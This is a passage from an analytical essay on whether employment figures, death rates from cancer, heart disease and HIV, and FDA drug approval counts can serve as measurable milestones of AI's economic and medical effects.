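Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

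Young Canadians tend to work in shops and restaurants, for example as cashiers and shelf stockers. *The Weakest Link*, a 2026 study of the Canadian youth labour market, finds that vacancies for such jobs have fallen more sharply than vacancies for other jobs. Language models can't do much of that work, so a slump in these jobs would lower total youth hiring even if AI had no effect.

Statistics Canada tried to explain the overall decline, while the American and French economists asked whether exposed occupations had done worse than others. AI could explain little of the overall decline but much of the difference between occupations. The Bank of Canada also compared occupations and found a gap. Unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations have had growing trouble finding jobs, while the rate at which people lose or leave jobs is about the same in exposed and unexposed work. The estimated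 gap between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, according to The Logic, though the bank's researchers warned against attributing this to AI alone.

The American and Canadian economies also differ. In the American sample, young people's employment in less exposed jobs was growing, which makes the fall in exposed jobs easy to see. Canadian employers were hiring less in all kinds of jobs. Almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026).

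Researchers in the United States, France and Canada, using different data, have found that job prospects have worsened for young people in exposed occupations, mainly through reduced hiring. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence of a decline, but the evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and nobody has shown a large effect on total employment.

### Wages and the coordination of AI agents

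Wages may be a better early indicator than employment. *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg for Google DeepMind's institute, predicts that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure (the number and size of competing firms). In a Substack summary, Imas writes that AI agents have improved exponentially, yet the economy looks almost unchanged, partly because people judge an agent working alone while production depends on organisations.

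Imas, Koh and Legg distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or mathematics, from coordination, which is the ability of agents to cooperate. They think the visible transformation may come from improvements in coordination. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying each piece of it on the market. A firm stops growing once the trouble of managing more people outweighs that saving. Very competent agents that cooperate badly would leave this limit on size in place, but if agents could coordinate well enough, it would no longer hold and the economy might look very different.

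Wages could change before employment does. For example, if a translator charges €100 for a document and AI becomes able to produce an acceptable version for €20, the client may keep the translator but ask for a lower price. The price of the work would then fall even though the translator still had a job and no firm had changed size.

In American payroll data so far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted the number of young people they employed rather than base pay. Base pay changes slowly, however, because employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff. Average pay can even rise when hiring stops. If a team has five juniors on $40,000 and five seniors on $80,000, the average is $60,000. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to $65,000, although nobody got a raise.

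A fair test would track starting salaries and freelance rates for the same kind of work in more and less exposed occupations. If pay fell while headcounts held steady, Imas, Koh and Legg would be right that wages drop before employment does. If junior jobs kept disappearing while starting pay stayed level, that order would be wrong, at least for beginners.

The claim about coordination needs a different comparison, between firms that run teams of agents and similar firms whose staff use a single assistant. If coordination matters, the first group should outperform the second when agents get better at dividing work and checking one another's output, even if the agents' coding scores have barely improved. This will be hard to observe because new models usually improve at everything at once, and Imas notes that most benchmarks do not yet track coordination.

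### Lag, attribution and manipulation

Payroll data come out quickly for economic statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published figures for June 2026 in August. Hiring also responds early, since a firm can leave a vacancy open without dismissing anyone. It can even fall before AI does the work, if managers freeze recruitment in anticipation. Total employment responds much more slowly. The Banque de France economists Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and the firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

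Changes in jobs and wages are easier to attribute to AI than changes in economic growth, because occupations that are more exposed to AI can be compared with those that are less exposed. However, the comparison gives only the relative gap between them, not the number of jobs that AI has destroyed or created. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect. A milestone based on the unemployment rate would not need exposure scores, but it would be a much worse indicator. Unemployment can rise for other reasons, as when the pandemic pushed the American rate to 14.8 per cent in April 2020. The milestone could just as easily miss AI's effects, since people displaced from one kind of work have usually found another.

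Employers have little room to falsify payroll records, which they also need for tax, but they can easily misstate why they cut jobs. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, while one that is replacing staff with AI may prefer to blame the economy to avoid a fight with a union. Counts of layoffs that employers attribute to AI are therefore poor evidence of how many jobs it has replaced, and could be too high or too low.

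Exposure scores are a less obvious weak point. GPT-4 produced the ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use, and Claude sorted the conversations behind the Anthropic index. Two companies with an interest in the results therefore made some of the measuring tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns with several other scores, so the choice of score probably did not create their result. A contract or law with an employment milestone would still need to fix the list of exposed occupations in advance, because reclassifying software developers or customer service staff could change whether the milestone is met.

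## Death rates from cancer, heart disease and HIV

Many hopes for advanced AI concern medicine, and death rates are the most direct measure of whether medicine is working. They also look hard to manipulate, because governments count nearly every death and no company can change the count by switching accounting methods. The United States has already used death rates to judge a research programme, the "war on cancer", but experts using the same records argued bitterly about whether it was succeeding.

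### The war on cancer

The National Cancer Act of 1971 greatly expanded American cancer research. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government agency in charge, later set a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, checked how the country was doing and concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". How badly it was losing depended on the measure:

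| Cancer deaths in the United States | 1962 | 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Per 100,000 people | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 170.2 | 185.1 | +9% |

Total cancer deaths rose much faster than the cancer death rate because the population grew. Most of the rise in the death rate came from population ageing, since cancer mainly kills older people.

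To adjust for age, statisticians calculate a death rate for each age group, multiply it by that group's share of a fixed reference population, and add up the results. Suppose that 90 per cent of a country's people are under 65 and die of cancer at a rate of 70 per 100,000 a year, while the other 10 per cent die at a rate of 1,000. The overall rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 163. Twenty years later both rates have fallen by a tenth, to 63 and 900, but a fifth of the population is now over 65. The overall rate has risen to 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 900, or 230, because the population is older. With the original mix of ages it would be 0.9 × 63 + 0.1 × 900, or 147, a fall of 10 per cent that matches the fall in each age group.

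When death rates for young and old people move in opposite directions, the choice of reference population can change the trend in the adjusted rate. Between 1970 and 1994, American cancer mortality fell by about 25 per cent among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20 per cent among older people. If the young rate in the invented country fell by 25 per cent and the old rate rose by 15 per cent, the adjusted rate would hardly move (from 163 to 162) with a reference population that is one-tenth old, but would rise by 6 per cent (from 256 to 272) with one that is one-fifth old.

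The choice of standard population affected a dispute in 1997. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) adjusted rates to the 1990 population and found that cancer mortality rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell by 1 per cent to 200.9 in 1994. The National Cancer Institute (1997) responded that its own calculation a year earlier had shown a fall of 2.6 per cent. Officials had been publishing rates adjusted to the younger populations of 1940 and 1970, which made recent trends look better. Both methods were legitimate, and each side's choice happened to favour its case.

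### Why longer survival can mislead

The NCI preferred to judge past progress by survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, which was rising. Bailar and Smith rejected this measure because it can improve without anyone living longer.

A man who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after developing a cough, and dies of it at 70 has survived for three years after diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumour at 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but he would have survived for seven years after diagnosis. Screening 100 such men would raise their five-year survival from zero to 100 per cent without preventing any deaths. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

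Screening also finds tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them are alive after five years. A new test then finds 50 more people with harmless tumours, all of whom survive. Five-year survival rises from 40 per cent to 60 per cent (90 out of 150), although 60 people still die.

Both effects were probably at work in the 1980s. In randomised trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and recorded much better survival, but overall mortality hardly changed. Recorded prostate cancer doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a new blood test spread, with no visible effect on deaths at the time.

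Early detection can still save lives. According to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), newer low-dose scans reduce lung cancer mortality among people at high risk by 16 to 24 per cent. Researchers measured this by comparing deaths in screened and unscreened groups, not survival after diagnosis.

### Who was right about cancer

The 1986 paper drew many letters. Vincent DeVita, then the NCI's director, and David Korn of Stanford objected that deaths in 1982 mostly reflected diagnosis and treatment between 1972 and 1975, when the special funding had only just begun. Bailar and Smith replied that most cancer deaths happen within two or three years of diagnosis, so big improvements in treatment by 1981 should already have been visible. The main exception they granted was breast cancer, which they put at 9 per cent of cancer deaths. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist,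 thought this exception was important because doctors had begun to widely use chemotherapy after breast surgery only in the 1980s, and the median patient lived for at least seven years.

Other colleagues wanted to leave out lung cancer because it dominated the total. Without it, the 8 per cent rise in cancer mortality since 1950 became a 13 per cent fall. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had been falling for reasons that had little to do with treatment, and leaving those out as well brought the change to less than 1 per cent. Bailar and Smith counted all cancers together so that no one could pick the diseases that suited an argument.

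The cancer death rate fell by 34 per cent between its 1991 peak and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). The NCI still missed its goal by a wide margin, since the rate had fallen by only about 9 per cent by 2000. Bailar and Smith were right about that, and that less smoking would do a great deal of good. Men's lung cancer death rate has fallen by 62 per cent since 1990.

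They were too pessimistic about treatment. Breast cancer mortality has fallen by 44 per cent since 1989, and Siegel and colleagues cite research attributing three-quarters of the improvement to treatment. Greenspan was therefore right that the benefit was coming. In 1986 the death rate correctly showed that treatment had achieved little so far, but it was a poor guide to research that had succeeded but not yet reached most patients.

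A death rate is also little help in deciding what to do next. Bailar suggested in 1997 that two-thirds of the NCI's budget should go to prevention. When The Cancer Letter, a specialist newsletter, asked where the figure came from, he called it a "rubber number".

### Dividing up the fall in heart deaths

The American Cancer Society estimates that the fall in cancer mortality has averted 4.8 million deaths. The estimate compares actual cancer deaths with the number expected if the death rate in each age group had stayed at its peak-year level. It does not separate the effects of drugs, screening and people quitting smoking.

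In 2007, Earl Ford of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and colleagues tried to answer that question for heart disease in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*. Over those two decades, the age-adjusted death rate from coronary heart disease roughly halved, from 543 to 267 per 100,000 among men and from 263 to 134 among women. If the 1980 rates had continued, 341,745 more Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of the disease in 2000.

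Ford and colleagues estimated the effect of each treatment by multiplying the number of patients by the share who received it, their risk of dying within a year and the reduction in risk found in clinical trials. For example, if 100,000 people have a condition, 80 per cent of them take a drug, 10 per cent would otherwise die within the year and the drug cuts that risk by a fifth, the drug prevents 1,600 deaths. Patients often take several drugs, and the benefits do not add up. One drug that cuts the risk by 20 per cent and another that cuts it by 25 per cent together cut it by 40 per cent, because the second drug can only reduce the risk left by the first.

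For risk factors, the researchers took the change in the population's average blood pressure, cholesterol and so on, and used long-running studies to estimate how many deaths a change of that size prevents. The result was this:

| Cause of the fall in coronary deaths, 1980–2000 | Share |
|---|---|
| Preventive drugs and care after a heart attack or heart surgery | 11% |
| Emergency treatment of heart attacks and unstable angina | 10% |
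| Treatment of heart failure | 9% |
| Surgery and similar procedures for chronic angina | 5% |
| Other treatments | 12% |
| **All treatments** | **47%** |
| Lower cholesterol | 24% |
| Lower blood pressure | 20% |
| Less smoking | 12% |
| More physical activity | 5% |
| Higher body weight | −8% |
| More diabetes | −10% |
| **All risk factors** | **44%** |
| **Unexplained** | **9%** |

The rounded figures for risk factors add up to 43 per cent. The unexplained 9 per cent, about 31,000 deaths, is small for a calculation with so many inputs, but it is not a margin of error, because the model could overstate one treatment and understate another by the same amount without changing the total. Trials also tend to enrol patients who take their pills, so a drug may do less good in ordinary practice than the model assumes.

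To estimate AI's contribution to a future fall in death rates, researchers would have to work out how many deaths a new drug prevented and how much later the drug would have arrived without AI. Ford's method helps only with the first step, and the second would be a guess.

The pace of decline can also change a lot without a breakthrough. Among American men, deaths from ischaemic heart disease, the kind caused by blocked arteries, fell by 4.4 per cent a year from 1999 to 2011 but by only about 2 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. A return to the earlier pace would speed up the decline by more than two percentage points a year, and AI would not necessarily be the cause.

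Progress against one disease can also raise death rates from another. David Mann, a physician responding to Bailar and Smith's paper, suggested that people saved from heart attacks were living long enough to die of cancer. Age adjustment removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all, because smokers run a high risk of both diseases. A smoker who survives a heart attack is more likely than others of the same age to get lung cancer.

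### Infections before and after effective drugs

Thomas McKeown, a British professor of social medicine, argued in the 1970s that medicine deserved little credit for the fall in deaths from infectious diseases. Tuberculosis was his best example. Deaths from it in England and Wales had been falling since the middle of the 19th century, but the first effective drug, streptomycin, wasn't introduced until 1947. McKeown estimated that streptomycin reduced tuberculosis deaths by 51 per cent between 1948 and 1971, but by only 3.2 per cent over the whole period from 1848 to 1971. He thought that better food explained most of the earlier decline.

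Both percentages can be right. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year, better living conditions bring that down to 10, and then a drug brings it down to 1. The drug accounts for 9 of the 99 lives saved each year, or about 9 per cent. It also prevents 90 per cent of the deaths that remained, which matters more to someone who has just caught the disease.

The historian Simon Szreter objected in 1988 that McKeown had credited nutrition mostly by ruling out other causes, and had undervalued what local governments did about water, sewage and housing. Szreter also argued that some of the recorded decline in tuberculosis may have come from changes in how doctors classified deaths. Victorian doctors could not reliably tell tuberculosis from other lung diseases, and recorded deaths from bronchitis and pneumonia rose while those from tuberculosis fell.

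Economists later found a better way to isolate a drug's effect, by comparing diseases it treats with diseases it doesn't. Labour economists similarly compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Sulfa drugs, the first effective medicines against many bacteria, came into wide use in the United States in 1937. They worked against some infections, such as scarlet fever, but not others, such as tuberculosis. In a 2010 study, Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith compared the two groups and estimated that by 1943 sulfa drugs had cut deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65 per cent and from pneumonia by 17 to 32 per cent, but deaths from all causes by only 2 or 3 per cent.

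The same approach could work for AI if it produced treatments for some diseases well before others. A sudden fall in deaths from pancreatic cancer right after a new drug came into use, while deaths from other cancers stayed on trend, would be far easier to interpret than a slightly faster fall in deaths from all cancers.

### How fast a death rate can move

In 1998 Frank Palella and colleagues published the best-known evidence of how combinations of drugs helped people with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. They followed 1,255 patients with severely damaged immune systems at nine American clinics. Early in 1995 the death rate was 29.4 per 100 person-years, or about 29 deaths a year for every 100 patients. By the second quarter of 1997 it was 8.8. The rate of three of the main infections that kill people with AIDS also fell, from 21.9 to 3.7 cases per 100 person-years.

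In between, doctors had begun to prescribe older drugs together with protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. Palella and colleagues did not assign treatments at random, so healthier patients might have been more likely to get the new combinations. But mortality fell in steps as treatment became more intensive. A randomised trial published in 1997 had also already found that adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs roughly halved the number of patients who developed AIDS or died.

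The fall soon appeared in national statistics. Death certificates listed HIV as the cause of about 43,000 American deaths in 1995, 31,000 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997. Deaths then levelled off at around 14,000 a year, partly because some people did not know they were infected or did not get treatment.

Several unusual conditions made this speed possible. The drugs were extremely effective, and people with advanced disease had been dying so quickly that any benefit showed within months. A blood test had existed since 1985, so clinics already knew many of the people who needed treatment. Regulators moved fast, partly by accepting quick laboratory measurements as evidence, and public programmes paid for many patients' treatment. HIV had also been the leading cause of death among Americans aged 25 to 44, few of whom die of other causes, so the fall in deaths was easy to see. Still, about 12 years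 passed between the discovery of the virus and the first protease inhibitor.

### Amodei's forecast for cancer

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. His main prediction for medicine is that such systems would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those five to ten years. He expects this to bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, cures for most genetic diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and much better treatment of heart disease and diabetes, and he thinks the human lifespan could double.

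Dario Amodei writes in "Machines of Loving Grace" that reductions of 95 per cent or more in both cancer deaths and new cases seem possible. For the death rate to fall by 95 per cent in ten years, it would have to fall by 26 per cent a year, since 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74. For the same reduction in five years, it would have to fall by 45 per cent a year.

| Death rate | Period | Average fall per year |
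|---|---|---|
| All cancers, United States | 2001–2023 | 1.5% |
| Coronary heart disease, American men | 1980–2000 | 3.5% |
| Lung cancer, American men | 2013–2023 | 4.7% |
| Melanoma, United States | 2013–2017 | 5.9% |
| Patients in Palella's HIV study | early 1995 to mid-1997 | 41% |
| All cancers, Amodei's forecast over ten years | – | 26% |
| All cancers, Amodei's forecast over five years | – | 45% |

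At the recent pace, a 95 per cent fall in the cancer death rate would take almost 200 years. The best recent example of a breakthrough is melanoma, a skin cancer. New drugs for patients whose melanoma had spread ended two decades without improvement in its death rate. The rate fell by about 6 per cent a year for four years and then by 1.2 per cent a year. For Amodei's forecast to come true, death rates would have to fall at least four times as fast as melanoma's did in those four years, for longer and across every major cancer.

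HIV shows that death rates can fall this fast when a treatment works and reaches nearly everyone. Because most people who die of cancer do so within a few years of diagnosis, cures would also lower the death rate quickly. But cancer is many diseases, and one discovery may not work against all of them. Patients also do not always get care that is already available. Only 18 per cent of Americans eligible for lung cancer scans had one in 2022.

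The forecast for new cases is even further from the present trend. The rate of new cancers in the United States has been rising by about 0.2 per cent a year since 2012. Better detection would at first raise it further, because doctors would find tumours that they now miss. The forecast for new cases could therefore appear to be failing while AI was helping patients, so the death rate is the better indicator.

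As with OpenAI's profit test, medicine could become able to prevent these deaths long before death rates fall, so anyone who bets on this forecast should agree in advance whether it is about what medicine can do or how many people die.

### Evidence from breast screening

So far, most of the evidence that AI helps patients concerns steps before the outcome, such as diagnosis. A 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, lists eight studies in which AI systems did better than doctors at diagnosis or at planning treatment. Nearly all used written cases or actors, and none measured whether fewer patients died. In one comparison on 76 real emergency patients, a model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for doctors.

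A randomised trial in Sweden comes closer. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women had breast X-rays. For half of them, two radiologists read the images, as is normal in Europe. For the other half, AI software scored each examination for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

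Finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, since the extra ones might be harmless. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These tend to be fast-growing and dangerous, and finding only harmless tumours would not change their number. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12 per cent. But the margin of error ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be chance. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the AI system was meaningfully worse than a second radiologist, and it showed that the system was not.

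Nobody yet knows whether using AI will reduce deaths from breast cancer, and this trial may never show it. Suppose doctors found breast cancer in about 400 women in each half of the trial, and one in ten of those in the half without AI died of it within ten years, which would be 40 deaths. If AI prevented 12 per cent of such deaths, the other half would have about 35, and a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

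Even a proven benefit would be hard to detect in national figures. The American Cancer Society expects 626,000 cancer deaths in 2026, including about 42,000 from breast cancer. If AI-supported screening cut breast cancer deaths by 5 per cent, there would be a one-time fall of about 0.3 per cent in total cancer deaths. The cancer death rate already falls by that much in less than three months.

### When death statistics appear and how they shift

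Final American death figures usually come out 11 months after the end of the year, according to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026). For 2024 they took 13 months. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reported that the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 1.7 per cent that year, close to the usual pace. Detailed analysis takes longer, and the American Cancer Society's reports for 2026 stop at 2023 for deaths and 2022 for new cases. If AI began to save large numbers of cancer patients in 2026, the society's annual analysis would probably show it in January 2029.

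Provisional figures come sooner, but they can be misleading. In 2025 the number of Americans who died aged 85 or over rose from 890,240 to 900,375, while the death rate for that age group fell by 7.6 per cent. These figures imply that the estimated population aged 85 and over grew by about 9 per cent in a year, compared with about 4 per cent the year before. Much of that jump probably occurred because the Census Bureau changed the starting point for its population estimates between the two years. Adding about a third of a million people to the estimate would lower the death rate from every disease of old age, including cancer, even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

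Changes in how officials classify causes of death have a similar effect. In 1999 the United States adopted a new version of the international rules. Government statisticians coded the same set of death certificates under both versions, and under the new one they counted 55 per cent more deaths from Alzheimer's disease, 30 per cent fewer from influenza and pneumonia, and 0.7 per cent more from cancer. Cancer is among the most stable categories, but 0.7 per cent is still about half the usual yearly fall in its death rate. Counts for individual cancers are less reliable. So many certificates record rectal cancer as colon cancer that the American Cancer Society reports deaths from the two together.

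Better diagnosis can also raise a recorded death rate. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers suggested in 1986 that cancer mortality among old people had risen since 1950 partly because doctors had stopped writing "senility" on death certificates and started identifying the tumour. AI that is good at diagnosis could similarly raise recorded cancer deaths for several years in countries where many people now die without a clear cause on record, even if it was also helping patients live longer.

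## The number of new drugs approved

A new medicine normally needs a regulator's approval before it can lower death rates, so approvals should respond to AI some years before mortality does. The best-known count comes from the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a running list of "novel" drugs, meaning drugs it has not previously allowed onto the American market. The list omits vaccines and gene therapies, which a different part of the agency handles.

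### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is strong enough, reaches the right tissue and seems safe. After tests in cells and animals, the company can try it in people. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) followed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each of them one drug tested against one disease:

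| Stage | Purpose | Typical time | Share that goes on | Left from 100 entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Find and refine a molecule | 2.5–4 years | – | – |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Check that human trials are safe enough | 1–2 years | – | 100 |
| Phase I | Test safety and dose in 20–100 people | several months | 47.3% | 47 |
| Phase II | Look for a benefit in up to several hundred patients | months to 2 years | 28.0% | 13 |
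| Phase III | Compare with a placebo or existing treatment in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 55.0% | 7.3 |
| Review | Regulator examines the evidence | 6–12 months | 91.8% | 6.7 |

The whole path takes 10 to 15 years, according to the review article *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. That is longer than most combinations of the times above because companies also need time to choose a target and prepare each trial. The gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

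The phase I success rate has fallen from above 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent, according to *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* by Norstella, Citeline's parent company. Companies now look for early biological signs that a drug works and stop sooner when they find none. They also abandon drugs because a competitor is ahead. A phase I "failure" is therefore often a business decision, which complicates comparisons between AI-designed drugs and others.

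Other estimates are higher. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found that about 14 per cent of large companies' drugs went from phase I to a first approval. Part of the difference arises because they count drugs, whereas Citeline counts programmes. If a company tests a cancer drug against five types of tumour and wins approval for one, Citeline records one success in five programmes, while Schuhmacher and colleagues record one success for one drug.

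### How much the count varies by chance

| Year | Novel drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 |
| 2017 | 46 |
| 2018 | 59 |
| 2019 | 48 |
| 2020 | 53 |
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to 9 October | 46 |

The FDA approved an average of 47 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2025. If approvals arrived independently at a steady average rate, the yearly count would typically differ from the average by about 7, the square root of 47, and would fall between roughly 33 and 61 in 19 years out of 20. The counts for 2017 to 2025 are all in that range. The 2016 count was lower, partly because the FDA had approved several drugs early, at the end of 2015.

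If AI raised the underlying rate of approvals by 10 per cent, from 47 to about 52 a year, it would take around nine years of data to distinguish the new average clearly from the old one. A doubling would be obvious within a year. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. If drug approvals rose in proportion, the FDA would approve about 470 a year.

The number of new drugs approved in 2026 may be close to the 2018 peak. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 up to 9 October, a pace of about 60 for the full year. *6 FDA Headlines You Missed in November 2026* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the agency approved the stroke drug asundexian in November, and *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (The Priority Review, 2026) reports the approval of two cancer drugs, giredestrant and bezuclastinib. These three bring the total to at least 49.

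AI-designed molecules cannot explain this. As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). AI may have helped companies run trials or write applications, but the number of approvals would not show that.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues plotted the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called the pattern Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because drug research had become exponentially less efficient while computer chips had improved exponentially. A halving every nine years is a fall of 7.4 per cent a year, so drug researchers would have had to become about 8 per cent more efficient each year to offset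 it.

Their paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, proposes four main causes:

- **Old drugs stay good.** A new drug has to improve on everything already available, including cheap generics. Scannell and colleagues compared this to a music business in which every new song must be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.
- **Regulators grow more cautious.** Each safety scandal brings stricter rules, and regulators rarely relax them afterwards.
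- **Companies spend too freely.** When drugs were very profitable, managers added staff and projects in the hope of being first.
- **Researchers trust brute force too much.** They assumed that studying molecules in more detail and testing far more of them would produce more medicines.

The last cause is the most relevant to AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and machines could test them much faster, yet output per dollar kept falling. Those methods sped up steps that were not holding the industry back. AI that designs better molecules could also fail to reverse the decline if the main difficulty is knowing which drug targets matter in people.

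The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) reported that the ratio had begun to rise, and attributed much of the change to better information, such as genetic evidence linking a target to a disease. The FDA approved about 23 novel drugs a year from 2001 to 2010, and the average has since doubled, though the industry also spent much more. If a doubling of approvals had been set as an AI milestone in 2010, it would have been met before any AI-designed drug was approved.

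The reversal also makes the baseline uncertain. An AI effect would be much harder to spot against a trend that economists and drug companies already struggle to explain than against a steady fall of 7.4 per cent a year.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The Boston Consulting Group produced the first systematic estimate of clinical success rates for AI-discovered drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined drugs from companies built around AI and found a phase I success rate of 80 to 90 per cent. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 molecules that had finished phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded. The phase II success rate was about 40 per cent, in line with past averages.

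These samples are small. With 21 successes out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent. In phase II, four of ten drugs succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

A sensible explanation for the gap is that Phase I mostly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule and how long it lasts there, while Phase II tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI appears to be good at making molecules with the properties tested in Phase I, but has not yet reduced the risk that acting on the target won't help patients.

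Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give a less favorable explanation for the phase I result, which is that most AI projects work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also notes that the companies supplied much of the data.

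For a 2026 report, the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, checked which drug programmes had really used AI and compared them with programmes at other small companies. The AI programmes had a phase I success rate of 75 per cent over the latest three years, which Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, calls a substantial advantage. They also did as well as the others in phase II, which is encouraging because drugs that had passed phase I only because it was easy should have failed more often in phase II. There are still few AI programmes, and success rates for the whole industry did not change.

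### What better phase I results would do to approvals

With round success rates of 50, 30, 60 and 90 per cent for the three phases and the review, the FDA would approve about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter trials (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.081). Raising the first rate to 85 per cent brings the total to about 14. Citeline's rates give 6.7, and replacing its 47.3 per cent for phase I gives:

| Change | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Phase II programmes needed per approval |
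|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Phase I success of 75% (IQVIA's figure for AI programmes) | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Phase I success of 85% | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Phase II success of 50% instead of 28% | 11.9 | 4.0 |

Raising phase I success to 85 per cent would produce about the same number of approvals as raising phase II success to 50 per cent, but would cost much more. Companies would still need seven phase II programmes for every drug that reached the market, and would have to pay for 38 more of them per 100 candidates. Bringing one drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and for the drugs that fail in them, according to ProMarket. If funding for later trials is the limit, a higher phase I success rate would let companies design fewer molecules, but would barely raise the number of approvals.

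There are also few AI-designed drugs. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 75 had entered trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials as of 2023, mostly in phases I and II. At Citeline's rates, about 14 per cent of drugs that begin phase II reach the market, so even if all 67 had reached phase II, they would lead to about nine approvals. Spread over five years, that is fewer than two a year, while the annual number of approvals typically moves by seven without any particular cause.

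### When faster design could appear in the count

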